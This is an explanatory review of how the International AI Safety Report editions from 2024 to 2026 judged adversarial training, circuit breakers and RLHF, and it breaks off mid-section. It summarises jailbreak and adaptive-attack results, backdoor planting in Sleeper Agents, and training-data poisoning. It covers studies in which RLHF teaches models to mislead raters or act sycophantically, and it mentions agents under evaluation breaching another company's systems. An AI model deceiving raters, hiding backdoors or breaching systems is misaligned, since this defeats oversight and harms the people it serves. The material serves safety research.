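# What the International AI Safety Report Has Concluded About Technical Safeguards, 2024 to 2026

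## What the report series is and how it words its judgments

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it since it began. The reports summarise published research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks. Governments back the project and nominate advisers to it, but independent researchers write the text.

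Part of every full edition covers safeguards, which are technical measures meant to prevent misuse or malfunction of an AI system, or to limit the damage. Since May 2024, the series has assessed several times how well the same safeguards work. To compare those assessments, a reader needs to know who wrote each edition, what evidence they used and what rules they followed.

### Origins and authorship

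The British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present, together with the EU and the UN, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), known as the Interim Report, appeared six months later, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), or the 2025 Report, preceded a summit in Paris. The second full edition, the 2026 Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared shortly before a summit in India.

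The First Key Update, a short supplement on capabilities and risks, came out in October 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they released it because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The *Second Key Update* (2025), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management.

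According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the UK Government commissioned the 2026 Report, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Bengio wrote in the forewords of the Interim Report and the 2025 Report that the government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any particular contributor or government. A sentence about a safeguard is therefore the writers' summary and does not necessarily reflect the view of every expert listed on the cover.

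An Expert Advisory Panel of national and international nominees comments on drafts. Its stated role has narrowed. In 2024 Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope and later providing feedback on the full draft", but the contributor pages of the Second Key Update and the 2026 Report describe its contribution as "technical feedback only". Thirty countries nominated members for the first two reports. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29, plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States is missing from the later list. The panel does not draft the text, so this absence did not directly affect how the findings were worded.

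The 2026 Report also has industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which build safeguards that the report assesses. The writers incorporate their comments "where appropriate".

None of these people may recommend policy, and every edition states that choosing a response is a matter for policymakers. So when the writers describe a safeguard as weak, they are not arguing for a law against relying on it, and when they describe one as promising, they are not proposing that governments require it.

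| Publication | Date | Contributors | Named writers | Evidence cut-off | Length | Where safeguards appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 | 17 | — | 90 pages before the references | 5.2 and 5.3 |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 | 5 December 2024 | 229 pages before the references | 3.4.1 and 3.4.2 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | — | — | — | Short supplement | In passing; its subject is capabilities and risks |
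| Second Key Update | November 2025 | — | 13 | — | Short supplement | First of its two main parts |
| 2026 Report | February 2026 | Over 100 | 33 | December 2025 | 156 pages before the references | 3.3, with open-weight models in 3.4 |

The column of named writers counts lead writers and other leads but not the Chair. The larger totals also include the advisory panel and the senior advisers. BISI's briefing, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists the full 2026 Report at 220 pages with 1,451 references.

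The series seems to have paused since then. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Second key update* (2025), revised on 1 June 2026, still gives the number of Key Updates as two. By early December 2026, no third Key Update or announcement of a third edition had appeared in the news.

Bengio also co-chairs a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel is separate from the report series, but its publications are easy to mistake for further instalments. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covered its preliminary report of 1 July. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. The brief concerns an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems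 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's language about safeguards is harsher than anything in the 2026 Report's summary. However, the panel had a different mandate and was examining an incident that happened months after the 2026 Report appeared, so its brief is not evidence that the series' conclusions have changed.

### What counts as evidence

Much AI research appears without peer review, and the writers of the first two reports accepted such work if it was of high quality. They listed six signs of quality:

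- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages comprehensively with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of them critically.
- It highlights its methodological limitations.
- It has been influential in the scientific community.

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report give the same list of six items, but the Interim Report calls them "criteria" and the 2025 Report calls them "indicators", which sounds a little less strict. The list omits replication and testing by an outside party. This matters for safeguards because the company that builds one often holds most of the data on how it performs. The sixth item also favours work that has had time to become influential. A paper on a new attack that defeats a well-known defence has had little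 time to do so, although it may be the most important paper of the year for judging that defence.

An asterisk beside a citation number marks an industry source. In the 2026 Report's table of language systems, for instance, the references for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 have asterisks, but the one for Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, does not. The asterisk implies nothing about the source's quality. It is most useful when a company is the source for claims about its own safeguards. For example, the Second Key Update uses the verb "reported" when it mentions that three developers had adopted stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring for new models, and all three citations have asterisks.

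### The four kinds of safeguard

Adversarial training means constructing inputs that make a model fail and then training the model to handle them. Developers use it mainly against deliberate attacks, though it can also reduce accidental failures.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate many of a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly.

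Refusal safeguards get a model to decline harmful requests, mainly through refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway.

Content detection means telling whether AI made a given text, image, recording or video. Some methods depend on a mark the maker adds, such as a watermark in the content or a signed provenance record attached to the file. Others detect statistical patterns in unmarked content.

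The series separates these categories less strictly than the definitions suggest. In the Interim Report, adversarial training exposes models to inputs "designed to make them fail", whatever form the failure takes. The Second Key Update describes it as training a model to resist attacks "by refusing inappropriate requests", which makes refusal part of adversarial training. The Interim Report treats content detection as a form of monitoring, while the 2026 Report's executive summary also counts tools for detecting AI-generated content towards societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. A reader who compares only the sections with matching titles will therefore miss some of the conclusions.

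### Reading a change of wording

Here, a judgment is what an edition says about how well a safeguard works, including the qualifiers. A judgment has hardened if a later edition states the safeguard's limits more firmly, and softened if a later edition describes the safeguard more favourably. It has stayed hedged if the qualifiers remain. For example, a judgment hardens if one edition says a filter "sometimes" fails and the next says it "routinely" fails. A judgment can also soften and stay hedged at once, as when an edition reports progress on a method but still warns that nobody has tested it outside the laboratory.

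The qualifiers are ordinary words such as "typically", "routinely" and "sometimes", and they seldom come with a percentage. Two careful writers could pick different ones for the same studies, so a change of adverb is weak evidence of a change in judgment unless something else changed too.

The wording of a judgment sometimes changes between editions because of new research or events that the later report cites. For example, the Interim Report found "no strong evidence" that the systems of the time posed a biological weapons risk. The 2026 Report states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Where a judgment about a safeguard changes and the later report cites no new study or event, another explanation is more likely.

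The cut-off dates limit which research each report could consider. Writing of the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI published test results for a model called o3. Bengio addressed those results in a separate note at the front, where he told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the assessments in the main text. The evidence in the 2026 Report stops before December 2025, so its judgments on safeguards are a year old and concern models that developers have since replaced.

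Most of the turnover in writers came after the 2025 Report. All 17 people who wrote or led the Interim Report also worked on the 2025 Report, with Sören Mindermann as scientific lead and Daniel Privitera as lead writer both times. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl then took over as lead writers. Only 13 of the 2026 Report's 33 writers had helped write the 2025 Report, and only four had been there since the Interim Report. This turnover may partly explain a change of tone between January 2025 and the autumn of that year.

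Some of the hedging in the later reports comes from their format, and would be there even for a safeguard that had improved a good deal. Safeguards take up roughly six pages in the Interim Report and 17 in the 2025 Report, which left room for limitations that the earlier writers may have known about but left out. Bengio also describes the 2025 Report as restructured to highlight evidence gaps, and by 2026 every section had a place set aside for them.

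The Second Key Update, by contrast, leans toward improvements in safeguards, because its purpose was to document what had changed since January 2025, and news about safeguards tends to be about improvements. If it does not mention an old limitation, there may have been nothing new to report. Omissions from the 2026 Report call for the same caution, because it narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped privacy, bias and copyright as subjects of their own. It has no counterpart to the 2025 Report's section on technical methods for privacy, but this does not indicate a changed view of those methods.

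The measure behind a judgment sometimes changes between publications. The Interim Report's summary describes how much effort it takes to attack a model's safeguards ("low to moderate effort"), while the Second Key Update gives the share of attacks that succeed within ten attempts. Neither measure can be converted into the other, because an attacker who succeeds on the ninth attempt may have spent two minutes or two weeks. A judgment based on the second measure may therefore seem harsher or milder than one based on the first, even when the safeguard performs just as it did before.

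The introduction to the 2025 Report repeats whole sentences from the Interim Report, including one recalling that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "could not always count to ten". In the next sentence, the writers updated the list of leading models but not the list of abilities, so the new models could still "write short computer programs". They did revise the matching passage in the key findings, where they dropped the word "short" and noted markedly better results on programming tests. An unchanged sentence about a safeguard may therefore mean that the writers looked again and reached the same view, or that they never reopened the question. New citations beside an old sentence make it more likely that they looked again.

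Agreement between editions needs the same care, especially between the last two publications. Clare and Prunkl led both the Second Key Update and the 2026 Report. Of the update's 13 writers, 11 also wrote the 2026 Report, including all of its chapter leads and core writers. The other two, Mindermann and Privitera, advised the Chair while the 2026 Report was being planned. The evidence is nearly the same too, since the update came out less than a week before the 2026 Report's cut-off, on 25 November 2025 according to the Australian government's page. A judgment that appears in both is one team's view stated twice in ten weeks, so the second statement does not confirm the first. A judgment that survived the change of lead writers during 2025 deserves somewhat more weight, because people who hadn't written it could have dropped it. Even then, it is better to check the studies behind the judgment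 and whatever other researchers have found since.

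## Adversarial training

A neural network that does well on ordinary inputs can still fail on inputs designed to defeat it. Researchers first studied this in image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. Jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness in chatbots. Adversarial training uses such failures as training data.

### How the method works

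One of the sources that Bengio cites for the method in the Interim Report is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Madry, Makelov and colleagues. They wrote adversarial training as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

- *θ* stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
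- *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is the correct answer. Each pair comes from *D*, the distribution of data on which the network should perform well.
- *δ* is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes that an attacker may make. For images, *S* might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.
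- 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs.

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change to each input that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer picks the parameters that minimise the average of those worst losses. Ordinary training instead minimises the average loss on the unchanged inputs.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so an algorithm alternates between the two sides. It takes a batch of examples, searches for a damaging change to each one, measures the loss on the changed versions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Then it runs a new search, because the updated network has different weak points.

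Madry and colleagues tested the approach on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly, but only 3.5% when an attacker slightly altered the pixels. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the attacked images to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on the unaltered ones to 87.3%.

The formula fits text less well. For a language model, *x* is a request and *y* is the response the developer wants, often a refusal. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so searching for a damaging change is slower. Nobody can write down *S* either, because an attacker may type anything. Developers therefore gather attacks from red teams (people whose job is to make the model misbehave) and from software that generates them. They pair each attack with the response they want and train on these pairs,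 so in effect they train against the worst attack found so far rather than the worst possible one.

### Why a finite set of attacks is not enough

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 10^100 different inputs only 20 tokens long. Bengio gave this as the obstacle in the Interim Report, saying that the number of possible inputs is exponentially large and a thorough search is intractable. The 2025 Report repeats the same sentence.

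The number alone isn't decisive, because ordinary training also covers a tiny share of all possible sentences, and models still handle sentences they have never seen. The difference is who chooses the input. Most users send requests that resemble the training data, so a model with a few rare failures does well on average, but an attacker searches for those failures and needs to find only one.

The main practical question is therefore how well training against some attacks protects a model against others. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues tested this in *HarmBench* (2024), which the Second Key Update cites for adversarial training. They trained a model with seven billion parameters against a pool of automated attacks, which an algorithm kept updating as the model learned. Attacks of the same family then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, a Meta model of the same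 size. The gains were smaller against attacks that differed more from those in the pool. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that broad protection might require training against several kinds of attack at once.

The 2025 Report adds two other reasons. It says that adversarially trained systems are especially vulnerable when they accept images as well as text, and that whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, which the model cannot learn from an isolated training example. The 2026 Report cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data, many of them spoken mainly in the Global South.

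A mathematical proof that a model behaves safely on every allowed input would remove the need for examples. The 2024 report found such proofs impossible with the models and methods of the time. The 2026 Report still describes them as unworkable for large models, and adds that they assume a model will meet the same conditions in use as in testing. Developers therefore patch each weakness after somebody finds it, a process that all the full editions call a game of "cat and mouse".

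### Training against changes to a model's internal states

A different response is to stop searching through texts altogether. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes these numbers and leaves the text alone. If *f* stands for the layers up to a chosen point and *g* for the layers after it, the objective becomes:

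$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *δ* is a change to the internal state, *ε* is the maximum size of that change, and *L* compares the model's final output with the desired response *y*. Internal states vary smoothly, so the search is fast, as it was with pixels. Many differently worded attacks may also push a model into similar internal states, in which case training against one such state could protect against attacks that no red team has thought of. But nobody knows which internal changes real texts can produce, so some of the training may target states that no text would cause, and a real attack may cause a larger change than *ε* allows.

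The Interim Report mentions this idea in one sentence, calls research on it preliminary and cites *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), by Casper, Schulze and colleagues. They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training on image classification, text classification and text generation, testing the models on kinds of attack that training had not included and on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. Latent training usually gave better protection against both, and better performance on ordinary data.

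In that study, the attacker tried to make the model's good answers worse. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, instead had the attacker steer the model towards a particular harmful answer. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than those trained with the *HarmBench* method, and the training needed orders of magnitude less computing power. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues attacked models by changing the numerical form in which they first receive text. They trained five models with two to seven billion parameters against these attacks, and all became substantially harder to attack with real text while remaining useful.

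Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), also act on internal states but involve no simulated attacker. The developer trains the model on harmful and ordinary exchanges, comparing its internal states with those of a frozen copy of the original model. On harmful exchanges, training pushes the model's states away from the copy's until the two no longer point in the same direction. On ordinary exchanges, it keeps them as close to the copy's as possible. When the finished model starts to produce something harmful, its internal states diverge from those the original model would have had, and the answer usually turns into nonsense.

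Zou and colleagues ran a range of automated attacks on two small open models. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of ten, fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. The adversarially trained model from *HarmBench* did worse, with an attack success rate of 31.7% and an MT-Bench score of 6.00. But that model had different training beforehand, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

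These results did not hold up well against other testers. Schwinn and Geisler, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), got past the defence every time when they had full access to the model. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had human testers attack four defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time, while the reported success rates for automated attacks were in single digits. The models had become much harder for one class of attacker to break, and the original evaluations had mostly tested them against that class.

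Dékány, Balauca and colleagues later argued in *MixAT* (2025) that training on internal changes alone leaves a model exposed to many attacks in real text, so they trained on both. They also used a stricter measure, which counts a request as a failure if any attack in the test gets through. By that measure, their models failed on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. This is real progress, but a determined attacker would also try attacks that were not in the test.

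### From "principal method" to "effective method"

| Edition | On the method's use | On how well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | "a principal method" | "helps improve robustness", but is "not sufficient by itself" |
| 2025 Report | "a commonly used technique" | helps, "though only to a limited extent" |
| Second Key Update | "an important approach" | improved during 2025, yet "remains imperfect" |
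| 2026 Report | "almost ubiquitously used" | "an effective method", but "robustness challenges persist" |

The 2025 Report is more critical of adversarial training than the Interim Report. The Interim Report praises the method in a paragraph heading and gives its reservation in the next subsection. The 2025 Report puts the reservation in the heading and adds that adversarially trained systems are "still generally vulnerable to attack". It cites no new study for that phrase. Research from 2024 supports it, but so does a good deal of research from before the Interim Report was published in May of that year.

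The change from "principal method" to the weaker "commonly used technique" means less than it seems to, because the evidence appears to be much the same. Each phrase has six citations, four of them to industry sources. By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report describes adversarial training as almost universal among leading models. None of these phrases describes how well the method works, since a safeguard can be widely used because it is good or because it takes few resources and nobody has anything better.

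The Second Key Update reports that researchers improved adversarial training in 2025 by scaling it up and finding better algorithms. However, seven of the ten papers it cites for this are dated 2024, and the one by Casper and colleagues had already appeared in the Interim Report. Four of the five papers on scaling are about generating attacks automatically, which helps defend a model only if the model is then trained on those attacks. The algorithms include circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues had presented as an alternative to adversarial training. The update's more favourable tone therefore reflects a wider reading of earlier work at least as much as developments in 2025.

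The 2026 Report calls adversarial training "effective" in a table that lists a benefit and a limitation for every safeguard. The table also applies that word to human feedback and to sandboxing, which restricts what an AI agent can affect. It gives a more favourable impression of adversarial training than the main text, where the Report calls the method "imperfect", says attackers are "consistently able" to develop new attacks, and concludes that modern systems remain "persistently vulnerable". Elsewhere in the chapter, the Report describes progress on worst-case behaviour as slow.

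The later editions judge adversarial training slightly more favorably than the January 2025 Report did. They acknowledge more progress but keep that report's central reservation, and the judgment is hedged in every edition.

### A warning that disappeared

The Interim Report states that adversarial training "can sometimes harm a model's performance or robustness". According to the report, image models often lose accuracy on ordinary inputs as they become harder to attack, so developers may decide against the method even where it helps. It also states that language models can become less robust to some attacks that training did not cover.

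Neither claim remains in the 2025 Report's section on training. The Second Key Update mentions a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but in a passage about removing dangerous capabilities. One of its examples there, *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning. The 2026 Report keeps only a general remark that stronger safeguards may reduce performance or usefulness. The writers never withdrew the warning or explained why they dropped it.

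The claim about ordinary accuracy came from research on images. Madry and colleagues measured the loss, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some classification problems make the conflict between accuracy and robustness unavoidable. In their example, the input contains one dependable clue and many weak ones. A classifier needs the weak clues to reach very high accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. The Interim Report cites Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues for the same trade-off, but in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) they argued against treating it as a law. They showed that images of different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle, and they blamed the loss in practice on the training methods.

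Newer studies of language models mostly support Yang and colleagues. The *HarmBench* model had a noticeably lower conversation score than the model it was compared with, but circuit breakers lowered the score on the same test by almost nothing, and Xhonneux and colleagues also kept their models useful. The size of the loss seems to depend on the method. But these studies used small models and standard tests, and a model can keep its score on such tests while refusing more of the harmless requests that users send. The Interim Report's claim was too broad to apply to language models unchanged, but an edition that described the loss as uncertain would have served readers better than one that didn't mention it.

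The claim about untrained attacks draws on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted a backdoor in language models, so that a particular trigger in the input caused bad behaviour. They then ran adversarial training on inputs that provoked the behaviour without the trigger. The models learned to behave well on those inputs and to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so the fault was still present and harder to find. The researchers had planted the defect themselves, which limits what the experiment implies about ordinary models. Still, it shows that a model can behave well on every input used in adversarial training and be no safer on an input that the training missed.

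Later research better supports a milder version of the claim. *HarmBench*, the tests by Li and colleagues and *MixAT* all found that protection against one kind of attack carries over poorly to others, but none found that training generally leaves a model worse off. The milder version remains in the series as the repeated point that developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it.

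### The balance between attackers and defenders

According to the Interim Report's summary, adversaries can typically find inputs that reduce the effectiveness of safeguards "with low to moderate effort". The 2025 Report's summary uses the same phrase, but about getting around safeguards rather than weakening them. Its body text puts the effort slightly higher, at "only moderate effort". None of these passages cites a measurement of effort in hours, money or skill, so the estimates are best read as the writers' overall impression.

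The two later publications judge safeguards less harshly, and their safeguards sections do not use the phrase "moderate effort". The Second Key Update says that "sophisticated attackers" still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The summary of the 2026 Report states that attacks "have become more difficult", but adds that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rewording a request, which takes little effort, or by splitting it up.

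The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) has since provided the kind of measurement that the phrase lacked, by comparing two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. They also found a way past every system they tested. These figures fit the 2026 wording better than the 2024 wording, at least for the best-protected models in the area their developers guard most closely. They are weak evidence about adversarial training in particular, because such systems also use filters and monitoring.

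The 2025 Report gives two answers on whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Its key information box describes advances in attack and defence "without a clear winner", while the body of the section twice says that attackers have the advantage. Both can be true if the box describes recent progress, with both sides gaining, and the body describes the overall position, with attackers still ahead. The Report does not draw that distinction, and a policymaker who read only the box would miss the conclusion that attackers have the advantage.

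The evidence since then favours the body text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although original evaluations of the majority had found attack success rates near zero. The structural reason, as the title indicates, is that a defender has to commit to a defence, and the attacker can then study it and respond.

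It is less clear whether this advantage will last. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first posted in 2024 and one of the papers behind the Second Key Update's sentence on scaling. They varied model size and the computing power spent on adversarial training and on attacks. More computing power steadily improved the attacks, even against adversarially trained models, and for every model in the study, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. But larger models learned from fewer adversarial examples, and the trend suggested that defenders of very large models might eventually gain the advantage. Most of the experiments involved sorting text into categories, so the forecast may not apply to chatbots that answer open-ended requests.

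The Second Key Update makes the gloomier claim that some evidence shows the cost of getting around safeguards falling relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. Its main example is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, who found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor. The number stayed the same for models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The result is worrying, but it concerns attackers who can insert material into a model's training data, and it does not track the costs of attack or defence over time. The 2026 Report's section on safeguards does not repeat the claim about relative cost, which seems right given how little evidence supported it.

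According to the 2025 Report, much of the recent progress in both attack and defence had come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Defenders were using internal states to block attacks, and one study had found that models represent refusal internally in a simple way that attackers can exploit. The Report predicted that if this trend continued, it might favour the defenders of closed models, because a closed model's developer can see its internal states and outsiders cannot.

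An old objection to this reasoning is that an attacker may be able to study a similar model and never need access to the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that attacks developed on open models also worked on some closed ones. The objection matters as long as good open models exist, and according to the Second Key Update, they are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

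The 2026 Report gives little evidence for the prediction made a year earlier. It notes that interpretability techniques have seen little use in production systems and that experts disagree considerably about their promise. It also describes monitors that read a model's internal computations, which it says detect deception efficiently but lack robustness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), published just after the Report's cut-off, gives more encouraging evidence. Researchers at Anthropic combined small detectors that read a model's internal states with ordinary classifiers, and the combination resisted attacks better and took less compute to run. Building such a detector requires access to the model's internal states, which is the advantage the 2025 Report referred to. However, this result concerns monitoring a model in use, and nobody has yet shown a comparable gain from interpretability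 in adversarial training itself.

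## Training on human feedback

To train a model against an attack, developers have to know how the model should have responded. For most requests, nobody has written down the ideal response, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on those preferences. Developers use it to make models helpful, and it is one way to train them to refuse harmful requests.

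RLHF trains a model to give answers that people approve of, which works well as long as people approve of the answers that serve them best. The main dispute about RLHF is about what a model learns when people approve of answers that serve them less well.

### How the method works

RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to imitate text, usually including some good answers written by people. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons.

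They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a number, called the reward. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

Here *x* is the request and *r* is the reward. If both answers have the same reward, the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is 50%. If *a* scores one point more than *b*, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points more, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

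Finally, an algorithm tunes the original model to earn high rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \Big]$$

- *π(y|x)* is the probability that the model being tuned gives answer *y* to request *x*.
- *π*<sub>ref</sub>*(y|x)* is the same probability for the original model.
- *β* sets the size of a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

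The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and does so best on answers similar to the ones they saw. Without a penalty, tuning can produce strange answers that score highly but no rater would like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As they tuned harder against a reward model, its scores kept rising, while a better measure of quality rose at first and then fell.

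Direct preference optimisation is a popular variant that skips the reward model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give its standard objective as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

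The rater preferred *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>*, and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and *β* again limits the drift. This method is easier to run than full RLHF, but the model still learns from the same comparisons, including their mistakes.

Another variant replaces some of the raters with an AI model. The Interim Report noted that partly automating feedback can greatly increase the amount of data. But an AI judge has its own biases. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, judge another model's arguments for an assigned answer. The assigned answer was correct half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it 72% of the time.

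### A worked example

Suppose a model receives a question that it cannot answer. It can reply "I don't know", or it can give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Before RLHF, it gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 80%. Raters who see both replies prefer the wrong answer in 70% of comparisons, because it looks helpful and they have no time to check it. (All these numbers are invented.)

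By the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer then earns a higher reward, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The last step of RLHF has a known best solution, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>. Applied to the two replies, this gives:

| Drift penalty *β* | Share of wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
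| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always does what raters only moderately prefer. A strong penalty limits the damage but also limits what the model can learn from good feedback.

If the raters caught the error more often, and preferred the wrong answer in only 40% of comparisons, the same training with *β* at 0.25 would reduce the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 5%. The outcome depends on whether raters prefer the wrong answer more or less than half the time.

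Suppose the model could also find the correct answer, but raters couldn't tell it from the convincing wrong one. Both would earn the same reward, so training wouldn't favour the correct one. All of this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

### What the first two reports concluded

| Edition | On the method | On its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | State-of-the-art techniques rely on human feedback or demonstrations | Better feedback data is "unlikely to be a solution on its own" |
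| 2025 Report | Same | Training can mislead people "by making errors harder to spot" |
| Second Key Update | "well-established" | Feedback can be "inconsistent, systematically flawed, or incomplete" |
| 2026 Report | "an effective way to have models learn beneficial behaviours" | Approval is "a flawed proxy" and can lead to deceptive or sycophantic behaviour |

The Interim Report says that human error and bias limit training on feedback, and warns that training can amplify even slight imperfections. It suggests collecting more feedback and making it more detailed, which would take more time and effort. But it adds that the amount of human feedback is tiny compared with the trillions of pieces of text from which a model first learns, so training on feedback may not fully remove harmful knowledge. The report therefore concludes that better feedback data would probably not be enough by itself.

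The 2025 Report kept most of this passage but slightly reworded the conclusion, calling better data "likely to form only a part of the solution". More importantly, it added evidence that training for approval teaches models to produce errors that people miss. This problem is more serious than the one in the Interim Report. A developer can address ordinary rater mistakes by hiring more raters and averaging their choices, but if training makes those mistakes more common, more training on the same kind of feedback may make things worse.

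The judgment became firmer between May 2024 and January 2025 because of new research. The three main studies behind the change appeared between June and November 2024, too late to be included in the Interim Report.

### Models that learn to mislead raters

The most important of the three is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tests whether ordinary RLHF, with no attempt to produce bad behaviour, makes a model better at its task or only better at looking right. The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could compare human approval with the truth.

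In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, a model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, 34 on average. Both models had about seven billion parameters.

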